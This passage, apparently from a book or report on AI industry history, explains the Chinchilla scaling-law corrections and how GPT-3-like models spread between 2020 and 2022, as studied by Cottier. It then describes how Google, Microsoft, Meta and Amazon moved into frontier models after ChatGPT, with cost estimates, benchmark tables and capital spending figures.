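E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on only D tokens.

The constants DeepMind published for Chinchilla were inaccurate. Without DeepMind's data, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph. The original constants fitted these runs poorly and implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, though Chinchilla itself had 20. The reported margins of error were also so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. One cause of the errors was rounding in the printed numbers. The other,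 which DeepMind's researchers confirmed, was that their fitting program had stopped too early.

Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with DeepMind's first two methods. Outsiders were thus able to check and correct a leading laboratory's formula using only its paper. But anyone planning a training run from the printed formula alone would have chosen too small a model.

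The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. Suppose that a developer has 6 × 10²³ FLOP to spend, about as much as Gopher or Chinchilla used. On Denain and Wu's assumptions about chips, with the same mid-range values as before, this would cost about $1.35 million. Since compute is about 6 × N × D,

N × D = 10²³

More parameters therefore mean fewer tokens. Replacing D with 10²³/N in the formula and setting the slope to zero shows that the loss is lowest when

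α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

At this point, 1 per cent more parameters would reduce the loss by as much as 1 per cent more tokens. Solving for N gives

N = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) = 0.1196 × (10²³)^0.5126 ≈ 7.4 × 10¹⁰

D = 10²³ / N ≈ 1.36 × 10¹²

The developer should train a model with 74 billion parameters on 1.36 trillion tokens, which is very close to Chinchilla. The predicted loss is

L = 1.817 + 0.080 + 0.076 = 1.973

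With ten times the compute, the same steps give 240 billion parameters, 4.2 trillion tokens and a loss of 1.921. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss above E by about a third, so returns diminish predictably.

The formula also shows how inefficient the earlier recipe was. The table applies the formula to four models as if all had been trained on DeepMind's text. Megatron-Turing NLG was the largest model of its type at the time.

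| Model | Parameters (billion) | Tokens (billion) | Tokens per parameter | Compute (10²³ FLOP) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 | 300 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 2.009 |
| Gopher | 280 | 300 | 1.1 | 5.0 | 2.000 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 | 270 | 0.5 | 8.6 | 1.995 |
| Chinchilla | 70 | 1,400 | 20 | 5.9 | 1.974 |

Megatron-Turing used almost 50% more compute than Chinchilla but had a worse predicted loss. A newcomer in 2022 could avoid that mistake by reading the published results. It could also train a much smaller model than GPT-3, which would be easier to engineer and run but would need far more training text.

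Developers have since moved further in this direction. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. A company that expects many users also has to pay for inference, so it may prefer to train a smaller model for longer. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens uses the same training compute as the 240-billion-parameter model above. Its predicted loss is 1.926 instead of 1.921, but it needs less than half as much computation for each token of output.

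The formula remains a good approximation. *Skaling* (2026) tested it on a large collection of training runs and found that it explained 99.5 per cent of the variation in loss. However, developers planning an unusually large model must predict far outside the fitted range, where the formula's errors were about three times as large as within it.

### What the curves left out

A developer could predict a model's loss before building it, but not what the model would be able to do. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in loss might hide sudden changes in ability. The predicted losses of Gopher and Chinchilla differ by only about 1.3 per cent, but Chinchilla scored more than seven points higher on MMLU. It still did worse than Gopher in four of the test's 57 subjects, including formal logic and econometrics.

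In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, explained why small differences in loss can matter so much. He compared a model that always chooses the right pronoun for a woman called Janelle with one that guesses between "he" and "she". Any reader would notice the difference, but pronouns make up so little of a text that the better model's average error would be less than 0.02 bits per character lower.

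Branwen also extended OpenAI's curve. A version fitted to the GPT-3 results,

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

gives GPT-3 a loss of 1.73, with C again in petaflop/s-days. A thousand times the compute would reduce that to 1.24. He then asked what new abilities such a model would have, and answered that he did not know and knew of nobody who did. A company could therefore estimate the price of a lower loss but had to guess what customers would pay for it.

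The formulas also treat every token as equal, so they leave out a lot of work on data. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and kept 570 gigabytes. They filtered it by similarity to higher-quality sources, removed near-duplicates, and added books and Wikipedia. Training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times on average but covered less than half of the filtered web text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite later work in which better text lowered the optimal number of tokens per parameter.

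The published results also could not give newcomers the engineering skill they needed, since the power laws described what an already competent team could achieve. GPT-3 was too big for the memory of one chip, so OpenAI had to split individual layers, and even single matrix multiplications, across many chips in a cluster that Microsoft provided. When a bug left some test questions in the training text, OpenAI could not afford to train the model again. At Baidu, the largest language models had higher error than the power law predicted until Hestness and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and the number of examples per training step.

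None of the formulas covers post-training, either. Brown and colleagues deliberately tested GPT-3 without it, so their paper offered little guidance on how to turn a base model into an assistant.

### Openness and two predictions from 2020

Nick Bostrom had described a possible downside of publishing such results before any of them appeared. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), he considered what would happen if developers shared their code, scientific findings and knowledge of what their systems could do. He expected mostly benefits in the short term, because more people could use the best techniques. He also gave two reasons why companies might publish out of self-interest. A laboratory that lets its researchers publish can hire better people, because talented researchers want to build a reputation. And the originator of an idea can still profit from being first,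 because copying it takes time.

Bostrom was concerned about the period when advanced AI arrives. Openness about code and science, and possibly about capabilities, could leave the leading projects closer together. A project that paused to make its system safer would then be more likely to lose the race, and competitors might accept greater risks to avoid losing. But he also thought openness could make it less likely that a small group would monopolise the benefits of AI. The scaling papers are a clear example of the openness he meant. They gave rivals a method and a way to estimate its cost, and GPT-3's test scores were evidence that the method worked.

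In 2020 it was unclear whether rivals would act on this. The researcher Andy Jones asked whether AI was in an "overhang", meaning that people had been able to build a far more powerful system for some time without realising it. He put the cost of GPT-3 at about $5 million for compute and perhaps $10 million for labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending around $20 billion a year on research and development and about the same on buildings and equipment. Any of them could spend $1 billion on a model a hundred times as large as GPT-3 without much strain, once its executives saw language models as a source of profit. Jones worried that GPT-3 would trigger such projects within months.

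Branwen agreed that the money was available but thought an arms race unlikely. He argued that competitors could copy OpenAI fairly easily but lacked "the courage of their convictions". In his view, Google Brain was too focused on practical, short-term work to bet on scale. DeepMind expected to reach AGI by inventing one component of intelligence after another, with the brain as a guide, and had enough money from Google to be patient. OpenAI had no such backer and could not win by DeepMind's methods, so it had less to lose by staking everything on scale.

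At first the evidence favoured Branwen. On 26 October 2020, five months after the GPT-3 paper, he noted that no other model had come near it. But the lack of published models was only weak evidence that other labs weren't interested. DeepMind finished training Gopher that December but did not announce it for another year. Jones was right that the large companies could afford to follow, though models a hundred times the size of GPT-3 did not appear within months.

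Branwen's essay quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who argued that the most important secret of the atomic bomb was that it could be built. Wiener thought that once scientists know a problem has an answer, capable groups elsewhere will find it within a few years. GPT-3 showed other laboratories that scaling worked, which was a good reason to expect belief in scaling to spread. By 2022 DeepMind was publishing a better recipe for scaling than OpenAI's. An editor's note from October 2025 answers "Roughly, yes" to the essay's question of whether GPT-3 would start an arms race over ever larger and more general systems.

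## Who followed GPT-3 before ChatGPT, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020 and released ChatGPT, the chatbot that turned language models into a mass product, in November 2022. Between those dates, ten other developers or partnerships trained models of roughly GPT-3's scale or larger. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 study by Ben Cottier at the think tank Rethink Priorities, records in detail who they were and what they spent.

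### Which models count as GPT-3-like

Cottier called a model "GPT-3-like" if it was trained to predict text token by token, with at least 10²³ FLOP of compute (about a third of what GPT-3 used) and enough data to roughly follow the scaling laws. The model also had to be dense, meaning that it uses its whole network to process every token. Some very large models use only a few parts of their network at a time, so their parameter counts are hard to compare with GPT-3's.

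The test uses compute as a stand-in for ability. Developers reported results on different benchmarks, and English benchmarks don't fairly measure Korean or Chinese models, but anyone can estimate compute from a model's parameters and training tokens. PanGu-α, which Huawei built with Peking University and other Chinese partners, shows why parameter count alone is a poor guide. It had 207 billion parameters, more than GPT-3, but was trained on only about 40 billion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, its training took about 5 × 10²² FLOP, half the threshold.

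The estimates can also differ widely. For HyperCLOVA, a Korean model from the internet company Naver, one public database gave 5.4 × 10²² FLOP, which would fail the test. Naver's own figures of 204 billion parameters and 560 billion tokens imply 6.9 × 10²³, which would pass easily. Cottier settled on 5 × 10²³.

To find candidates, Cottier filtered Epoch AI's database of AI models, asked people in the field about others, and checked a list of Chinese models compiled by two other researchers. Thirteen models released by 1 September 2022 qualified, counting GPT-3. The table shows ten of them, along with two well-known attempts that fell short, but omits DeepMind's Chinchilla and an earlier Google model, LaMDA-PT. The dates are mostly estimates of when training finished, and the last column is Cottier's judgement.

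| Model | Developer | Country | Parameters (billion) | Trained by | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | Huawei and partners | China | 207 | October 2020 | Worse |
| Gopher | DeepMind | United Kingdom | 280 | December 2020 | Better |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver | South Korea | 204 | May 2021 | Possibly as good |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | AI21 Labs | Israel | 178 | June 2021 | Similar |
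| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | United States | 530 | July 2021 | Better |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | China | 245 | July 2021 | Probably similar |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory | China | 260 | September 2021 | Probably similar |
| PaLM | Google Research | United States | 540 | November 2021 | Better |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | International | 20 | January 2022 | Worse |
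| OPT-175B | Meta | United States | 175 | January 2022 | Similar |
| BLOOM | BigScience | France and international | 176 | July 2022 | Similar |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu | China | 130 | August 2022 | Probably better |

Cottier studied nine models in depth, including GPT-3, PanGu-α and GPT-NeoX-20B. He gave priority to models that resembled GPT-3, were attempts to copy it, or seemed to be influenced by it. This selection suits a study of how capability spreads, but makes the nine models a poor sample for judging how many developers would have reached the same scale without GPT-3.

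Cottier also acknowledged that many of his figures could be wrong by a factor of several in either direction. Rethink Priorities notes that he often generalised from a few cases in one narrow field, and that many of the conclusions rest more on argument and intuition than on hard evidence. He consulted about 30 experts, 17 of them with experience of large language models, but got information directly from the developers of only three of the nine. In the notes to his database, he warns that most cells will stay empty and that his sources are not always the best available. He did most of the research between April and August 2022, so it largely leaves out later developments.

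The study covers a narrow field, and other kinds of AI may spread faster. One reader of the study pointed out that much smaller developers soon came close to matching DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator.

### Twelve months to a comparable model, 23 to a copy

In May 2021, twelve months after the GPT-3 paper, Naver announced HyperCLOVA, the first publicly known GPT-3-like model from another developer. Cottier was only 50 per cent confident that it was as capable as GPT-3. DeepMind had finished Gopher, the strongest rival to GPT-3 in early 2021, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but did not reveal it until December 2021.

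Meta's OPT-175B, released in May 2022, was the first successful published replication of GPT-3, 23 months after the original. To count as a replication, a model had to have the same design as GPT-3, aim to reproduce it, and score within two percentage points of it on the same tests. OPT-175B only just qualified, as it was about 2 per cent less accurate on average across the 14 benchmarks used to test both models.

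The 23 months between GPT-3 and OPT-175B are a poor measure of how hard GPT-3 was to copy. By Cottier's count, nine other GPT-3-like models appeared before OPT-175B, and their developers could probably have copied GPT-3 if they had wanted to. They instead changed something, such as the size, language or training recipe, because a new result wins more attention than a repeat of an old one. Meta took an estimated 78 days to go from starting the OPT-175B project to having a trained model, including 33 days for the training run, and published four months later.

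### What replication cost

Cottier estimated the resources behind both models. The ranges in brackets are those he was 90 per cent confident contained the true value.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including experiments and failures | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
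| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Project length | 92 days | 78 days |

The final training run became about seven times cheaper in two years, mainly because of better chips. OpenAI had used Nvidia's V100, while Meta used its successor, the A100, which has two and a half times the peak speed and more than twice the memory. The extra memory lets a developer split the model across fewer chips. Andy Jones's figure of $5 million for GPT-3's compute is at the bottom of Cottier's range, so the cost could have fallen by much less than a factor of seven.

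Skill also saves money. Cottier worked this out with a simple formula:

total compute cost = k × F × p × d ÷ u

Here F is the FLOP in the final run and p is the list price of one FLOP on a rented chip running at full speed. The other three terms depend on the team. The multiplier k covers experiments and failed runs, d is the fraction of the list price the team pays, and u is the share of the chips' peak speed it achieves. For GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP on A100 chips at Google's 2022 prices, F × p is about $0.82 million.

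A leading laboratory might spend only as much on preliminary work as on the final run (k = 2), own its chips (d = 0.3) and reach half their peak speed (u = 0.5):

$0.82 million × 2 × 0.3 ÷ 0.5 ≈ $1 million

A less experienced team might need five times the compute of the final run (k = 5), rent chips at a discount for a year's commitment (d = 0.63) and reach 30 per cent of peak speed (u = 0.3):

$0.82 million × 5 × 0.63 ÷ 0.3 ≈ $8.6 million

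The same model therefore costs the second team almost nine times as much. Allowing some margin, Cottier concluded that only the top three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 by May 2022 for about $2 million. With about $10 million, a team of four could have done it if they had a combined two years' experience training models with at least a billion parameters. He admitted that the formula was crude and thought there was a 70 per cent chance that these conclusions were roughly right.

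The Chinchilla recipe appeared to make replicating GPT-3 even cheaper. Using the inaccurate constants that DeepMind published, Cottier calculated that a 15-billion-parameter model could match GPT-3's loss with a third of the compute. With the corrected constants, a matching model would need about 41 billion parameters, about 780 billion training tokens and 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, which is about 60 per cent of GPT-3's compute. Cottier had used the larger saving to guess that about 20 more developers would build GPT-3-like models by August 2024, so his forecast was less well supported than it appeared.

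### Why EleutherAI fell short

The only other open attempt to copy GPT-3 that Cottier counted as serious came from EleutherAI, a collective of independent researchers formed for that purpose. The group had no budget and at first trained on processors that Google lent to researchers for free, but these were not enough for a model of GPT-3's size. Then CoreWeave, a young cloud company, offered it free use of graphics chips. CoreWeave wanted to have its equipment tested and to learn what customers who trained large models would need.

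CoreWeave's budget and a worldwide chip shortage limited how many chips it could offer. In February 2022 EleutherAI announced GPT-NeoX-20B, which had 20 billion parameters instead of GPT-3's 175 billion. Training used an estimated 9.3 × 10²² FLOP, just below Cottier's threshold, and the model performed clearly worse than GPT-3.

Lack of compute was the main reason EleutherAI did not train a model the size of GPT-3, but perhaps not the only one. Sid Black, one of the two people who did most of the work, told Cottier there was a 40 to 50 per cent chance that the team had the necessary skill and lacked only the chips. Cottier suspected that this was optimistic, since a model nearly nine times as large as the one they trained would have brought problems new to the team. But EleutherAI ran its chips at 38 per cent of peak speed, which is respectable for any laboratory, and spent only a third of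 its compute on preliminary work. Stella Biderman, the other main contributor, attributed this partly to practice on smaller models and partly to luck.

### How the capability spread

Published papers were the most widely used route. In all nine of Cottier's cases, the developers disclosed the network's design and its hyperparameters, the settings (such as the learning rate) that a developer chooses before training. EleutherAI adopted GPT-3's hyperparameters, which Cottier thought saved it about a month. He estimated that a full list of hyperparameters saves a copier around 8 per cent of the total compute. Knowing that the effort would be worthwhile helped developers more.

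Open code helped teams with less engineering experience. OpenAI kept its training software private, but Nvidia published Megatron-LM, a program for splitting a large model across many chips, and Microsoft published a similar tool, DeepSpeed. The teams behind Jurassic-1 Jumbo, GPT-NeoX-20B, OPT-175B and BLOOM all used Megatron-LM. These tools saved time and prevented mistakes but did little to reduce the cost of compute. Cottier guessed that gaps in the available code still delayed EleutherAI by two months and Meta by two weeks.

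Sponsors paid for compute in several other cases. French research agencies gave BLOOM about €3 million worth of time on a public supercomputer. Hundreds of volunteers and the company Hugging Face developed the model as the BigScience project. In China, the government-sponsored Peng Cheng Laboratory supplied computing support for Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, and the startup Zhipu paid for the training of Tsinghua University's GLM-130B. Sponsorship let more groups build large models but did not advance the frontier, since the Western groups that relied on it were catching up with what OpenAI had done in 2020.

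Cottier ranked publicity above both code and sponsorship. OpenAI had delayed the GPT-3 paper by some months and written it to avoid excitement. Google searches for "GPT-3" stayed at 1 or 2 per cent of their eventual peak for six weeks, then jumped in mid-July 2020, when people with early access began posting examples on Twitter of GPT-3 writing working software. These examples, which anyone could understand, drew far more attention than the paper's test scores. It is harder to establish whether the attention changed what laboratories did, and Cottier himself was very unsure.

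Some of the followers might have built similar models without GPT-3's example. DeepMind had begun scaling up its language models before GPT-3 appeared, though Geoffrey Irving, a senior researcher on Gopher, told Cottier that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Cottier estimated from trends in training compute and one expert's opinion that GPT-3 had arrived 11 months early. His best guess was that without OpenAI's papers, another developer would have made the same discovery about six months later, with a range of one to 18 months. The papers therefore probably brought the competition forward by months rather than years. Cottier found no case of anyone stealing or leaking a GPT-3-like model, but a successful theft might well have stayed secret.

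### What held others back

Compute was the main barrier for most organisations. Cottier estimated that a typical project spent 16 times as much on compute as on salaries, and 31 times as much as on collecting raw text. He was 85 per cent confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model came from a company with an AI research business and more than $10 million, or from a partnership that included such a company. No university, volunteer group or government laboratory had built such a model alone.

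Expertise was the second barrier, and a bigger one than salaries suggest, because few people had trained a model of this size and a newcomer could not easily hire them. About 40 per cent of the people on a typical core team worked on infrastructure, keeping hundreds or thousands of chips busy and working out what had gone wrong in training runs. Universities struggled to attract these engineers, whose work does not lead to a doctorate.

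Google had the chips and the engineers before OpenAI trained GPT-3, so neither barrier explains why it took until about November 2021 to surpass GPT-3 with PaLM. Iulia Turc, who had worked on language models at Google, told Cottier that the company clearly had the resources but that it was unclear whether such a model would have been a priority. Cottier thinks that before GPT-3, DeepMind and Google did not appreciate how useful such models were and how predictably they improved with scale.

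This fits Branwen's doubt in 2020 that competitors had the conviction to follow OpenAI, at least for Google. But he was wrong about how many would follow. In October 2020 he remarked that no other model had come near GPT-3. DeepMind started training Gopher a few weeks later, and within two years Britain, China, Israel, South Korea and France (if BLOOM counts as French) had all produced GPT-3-like models.

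Jones was more accurate about money. Each of these models required roughly $1 million to $10 million of compute, and even $10 million was only 0.05% of the yearly research budget he had cited for Google, Amazon or Microsoft. PaLM, the largest of the models, had about three times as many parameters as GPT-3, and nobody had attempted the billion-dollar project that Jones thought the big companies could afford. AI21 Labs made the biggest bet relative to its means. It had reportedly raised a total of $34.5 million when it announced a model that cost a few million dollars to train.

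## How Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon turned to frontier models after ChatGPT

Andy Jones had expected the big technology companies to pay for much larger models once their executives saw a profit in them. GPT-3's test scores had not persuaded most of the executives, but ChatGPT did within a few months.

### ChatGPT's first months

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". Its model came from the GPT-3.5 series, the successor to GPT-3, and OpenAI had post-trained it to hold a conversation. Specialists found little new in it. Developers could already pay OpenAI to use similar models, and Google had demonstrated its own chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021, but ChatGPT was open to the general public.

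Sam Altman announced five days after ChatGPT's release that it had passed a million users. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. TikTok had taken about nine months to reach that level, and Instagram two and a half years. The UBS figure is rough because it was based on outside measurements of web traffic, but OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users in November 2023. OpenAI began charging $20 a month for a better version in February 2023, and by the end of the year the press reported that its revenue was running at about $1.6 billion a year.

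The scaling papers had let companies estimate what a better model would cost. After ChatGPT, companies also had evidence that people would pay for one. A large company could respond by building a frontier model, buying a stake in a developer that was building one, or renting computing power to all the developers. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each chose a different mix of these options.

### Google

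In November 2022 Google had nearly everything it needed to lead. Its researchers had invented the transformer, it designed its own AI chips, and its PaLM model was stronger than GPT-3, but it had not used any of this to release a widely available chatbot. In December Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told staff that a chatbot's mistakes would damage Google's reputation more than a startup's. Google also earned most of its money from advertisements, many of which appeared beside search results that a chatbot might replace. The *New York Times* reported that month that Google's managers had declared a "code red".

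Google announced Bard, its answer to ChatGPT, in February 2023. An advertisement showed Bard making a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope, and the company's market value fell by about $100 billion in a day. In April its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, merged Google Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind, led by Demis Hassabis. He said one team backed by all of Google's computing power would make faster progress.

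The merged laboratory released Gemini in December 2023, nine months after OpenAI's GPT-4, and came close to matching it. Google reported that the largest version of Gemini scored 90.0 per cent on the MMLU benchmark, against 86.4 for GPT-4, but Gemini had used a more elaborate method of answering. When both models answered in the standard way, Gemini scored 83.7 per cent and GPT-4 scored 86.4.

Google's position has risen and fallen since. Gemini 3, released in November 2025, was strong enough that Altman declared a "code red" of his own at OpenAI. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, recalls that some observers then feared Google was pulling away for good. By August 2026 he judged that it had fallen behind again, and he suspected a mixture of internal politics and lack of focus. By December its newest Gemini models were again among the strongest available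 to the public. Google's early lead in research, its own chips and the most experienced staff have kept it near the front, but it has not held first place for long.

Google also follows the other two strategies, in addition to building its own models. It has held a stake in Anthropic since early 2023, and in October 2025 it agreed to supply the company with up to a million of its chips.

### Meta

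Meta had a respected research laboratory and its own model built to match GPT-3, OPT-175B. Two weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Meta put Galactica, a language model for scientists, online. It withdrew the demonstration after three days because critics showed that the model invented facts, a fault that did not stop ChatGPT from becoming a huge success.

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for access. Someone posted the weights publicly about a week later. Meta had trained the 13-billion-parameter version on a trillion tokens, far more than the Chinchilla recipe calls for, and it outperformed GPT-3 on most of the tests Meta reported. Meta then made open weights its policy. Llama 2, released in July 2023, was free for most commercial uses. A year later Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest model had 405 billion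 parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the rule of six, training it took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than a hundred times as much as GPT-3.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, offered two main reasons for giving away such an expensive model. He did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's AI the way its apps depended on Apple's phones. And because Meta earned its money from advertising, it lost little by letting others use the model for free.

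This policy weakened after Llama 4 disappointed users in April 2025 and Meta postponed the largest version. That June, Zuckerberg reorganised the company's AI work as Meta Superintelligence Labs. He recruited Alexandr Wang to lead it from the data company Scale AI, in which Meta had just bought a 49 per cent stake for $14.3 billion. Zuckerberg said his aim was "personal superintelligence" for everyone, and warned that Meta would be more careful about which models it released openly. In September he said that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow was the greater risk.

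The new laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 with closed weights. Meta later released an open version, which Amazon (2026) included in a comparison of thirteen models published in December. On DeepSWE, a programming test, Muse Spark Open scored 56.6 per cent, against 71.2 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 75.2 for Anthropic's Fable 5.2. On Amazon's test of very long tasks, it scored 1.2 per cent, against 72.6 for Fable 5.2. Amazon was promoting a competing model and did not test Meta's closed models, which may well be better. Still, there is no sign in these scores that Meta's spending has allowed it to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic.

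### Microsoft

Microsoft's position in November 2022 rested on the $1 billion it had invested in OpenAI in July 2019. It had also supplied the chips that trained GPT-3. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later explained the investment decision to students at Stanford, 许 reports in *微软CEO纳德拉：AI时代护城河不在模型，而在公司独有的学习回路*. Nadella recalled that Microsoft had long wanted software that could handle ordinary language, though it was not among the firmest believers in deep learning. He said it was receptive when OpenAI, at the time of the scaling laws paper, wanted to improve the transformer with more data and compute. He thought the main bet, besides the money, was to concentrate very scarce computing power on one project.

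The dates do not quite fit this account. Kaplan and colleagues published their paper in January 2020, six months after the investment, so it could have influenced the first billion dollars only if OpenAI shared the results early. The paper better explains why Microsoft kept investing. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Microsoft announced a further investment, which press reports put at $10 billion. In February it added an OpenAI model to its search engine, Bing, and Nadella told an interviewer that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google dance.

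The investment gave Microsoft early access to the best models but left it dependent on OpenAI. In August 2025 Microsoft began releasing its own large models, starting with MAI-1-preview. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and the head of Microsoft AI, told staff that the company should be able to build "world class frontier models in house of all sizes", while using other developers' models where it made sense. Warren reports in *Microsoft ai training capacity investments in house models* that Suleyman called the 15,000 H100 chips used for MAI-1-preview a tiny cluster. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total stock of chips at the end of 2025 was more than a hundred times as large. In October 2025 a new agreement left Microsoft with about 27 per cent of OpenAI and allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI on its own.

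In June 2026, Suleyman announced seven more in-house models and what he called a "superintelligence lab" (Suleyman, *Building a hill-climbing machine*, 2026). His team's stated reason for building came from the scaling papers. *Microsoft Build 2026* (Microsoft AI, 2026) says that steady exponential growth in compute brings predictable advances and that "the scaling laws are holding". One of the seven, MAI-Thinking-1, began with a base model trained on 30 trillion tokens, a hundred times as many as GPT-3. Microsoft then made specialised copies of this model and distilled them into a single student model (*microsoft strikes out on its own*).

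Nadella's reasons had more to do with control. In an interview that 卜 summarises in *微软CEO深度访谈*, he noted that Microsoft was now competing with people whose names he had not heard in 2018, and he wanted the company to have a model it controlled from end to end, in addition to OpenAI's. Microsoft also wanted to save money. Wheatley (2026) reported in July, in *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models*, that it was replacing both companies' models with its own for that reason.

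Microsoft also rents out computing power, but Nadella told the same interviewer that it had declined to sell raw chips to a number of new AI laboratories, even though that would have been "easy money". He expected successful laboratories to build their own data centres eventually, and preferred to keep scarce chips for business customers and Microsoft's own applications and research. *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that by July, Microsoft's Copilot assistant was getting chips ahead of customers of its cloud service, Azure. By choosing who gets chips, a supplier that also competes with its customers can affect how many rivals there are.

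### Amazon

In 2022 Amazon had the world's largest cloud business and a well-known voice assistant, Alexa, but no prominent language model. In mid-2023 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, put Rohit Prasad, Alexa's chief scientist, in charge of a new artificial general intelligence group to build the company's most ambitious models. That September Amazon also agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. By June 2026 the total was $33 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic*. Amazon's Bedrock service sells access to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and others, so Amazon earns money whichever of them is best.

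Amazon's own models had less success. It launched the Nova family in December 2024, promoting it mainly on price and speed, and later added several more models, including the high-end Premier. Peter DeSantis, who took charge of Amazon's AI models and chips a year after the launch, admitted in June 2026 that the models "haven't been at the very frontier" for the most demanding work. He hoped they would be considered among the leading ones within a year.

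In July Amazon shifted from offering a broad range of ordinary models to attempting one very good one. It began winding down most of its Nova family, including Premier, the multimodal Omni, the video generator Reel and the image generator Canvas, according to a *Business Insider* report cited in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Amazon Winds Down Most Flagship AI Models in Strategy Overhaul* (2026). The models stayed available to existing customers but were no longer a priority. Amazon had also closed its AGI Lab. *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) calls this a retreat, but adds that the resources went to a new team, Frontier Model Research, under the robotics researcher Pieter Abbeel.

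That model, Ergo, appeared on 1 December 2026. *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses only 55 billion for each token. An answer therefore takes about a twentieth of the computation that a dense model of the same size would need. Amazon published the weights to give customers more control over the model. The strongest open models were Chinese, and *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that Amazon also released the weights because customers had asked for an open-weight model from an American provider.

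Amazon tested Ergo against Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, and against two generations of closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The table shows some of the scores, in per cent except for AutomationBench-AA, which has its own scale. The first two tests are Amazon's own.

| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Best closed model, current generation | Best closed model, previous generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
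| AI SWE (software engineering) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 | 55.3 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (very long tasks) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 72.6 | 7.3 |
| DeepSWE (programming) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 75.2 | 69.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 46.2 | 63.3 | 65.2 | 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 (scientific work) | 21.3 | 35.7 | 70.2 | 9.0 |
| AutomationBench-AA (office work) | 70.0 | 73.3 | 76.4 | 47.3 |

On the longest and hardest tasks, Ergo is much closer to the previous generation than to the current one, although its DeepSWE result alone would suggest that Amazon had caught up. Ergo beats Kimi on all three of Amazon's private tests but on only one of the nine public ones. Amazon considers its private tests more objective because it kept their data out of training. That is an advantage, since public tests can leak into training text. But Amazon drew the private tasks from its own businesses, so its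 own model may do unusually well on them.

Ergo also helps Amazon sell cloud computing. Customers can rent it through Bedrock, and a faster version runs on Amazon's new inference chips, producing 2,200 tokens a second instead of about 400. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) quotes DeSantis promising to adapt partners' models to the same chips. In *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026), Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, says that Ergo "keeps them in the model game, but it doesn't leapfrog anyone".

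### What the four companies spent

All four companies greatly increased their capital spending, which pays for data centres, chips and other long-lasting equipment. These figures come from their annual accounts. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, and its figures leave out equipment on long leases. Including that equipment would raise its later figure to about $88 billion.

| Company | Capital spending, 2022 ($ billion) | Capital spending, 2025 ($ billion) |
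|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | about 130 |
| Google (Alphabet) | 31 | 91 |
| Meta | 32 | 72 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 65 |

Spending rose again in 2026. Early in the year, Alphabet forecast spending of $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. By July, Amazon expected to spend $220 billion, according to Herrera. 林 (2026), in *微软CEO纳德拉：企业必须掌握AI主权，避免过度依赖单一大模型*, estimates Microsoft's spending on the order of $100 billion and says its main purpose is to serve a wide range of customers besides OpenAI.

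These sums are a poor guide to which company is trying hardest to lead. Amazon's total includes warehouses, and much of what the three cloud companies build serves customers, including developers of competing models. Amazon spent the most of the four but achieved little with its own models until Ergo. Meta has depended much less on outside customers for its data centres, so its spending is better evidence of its own ambitions.

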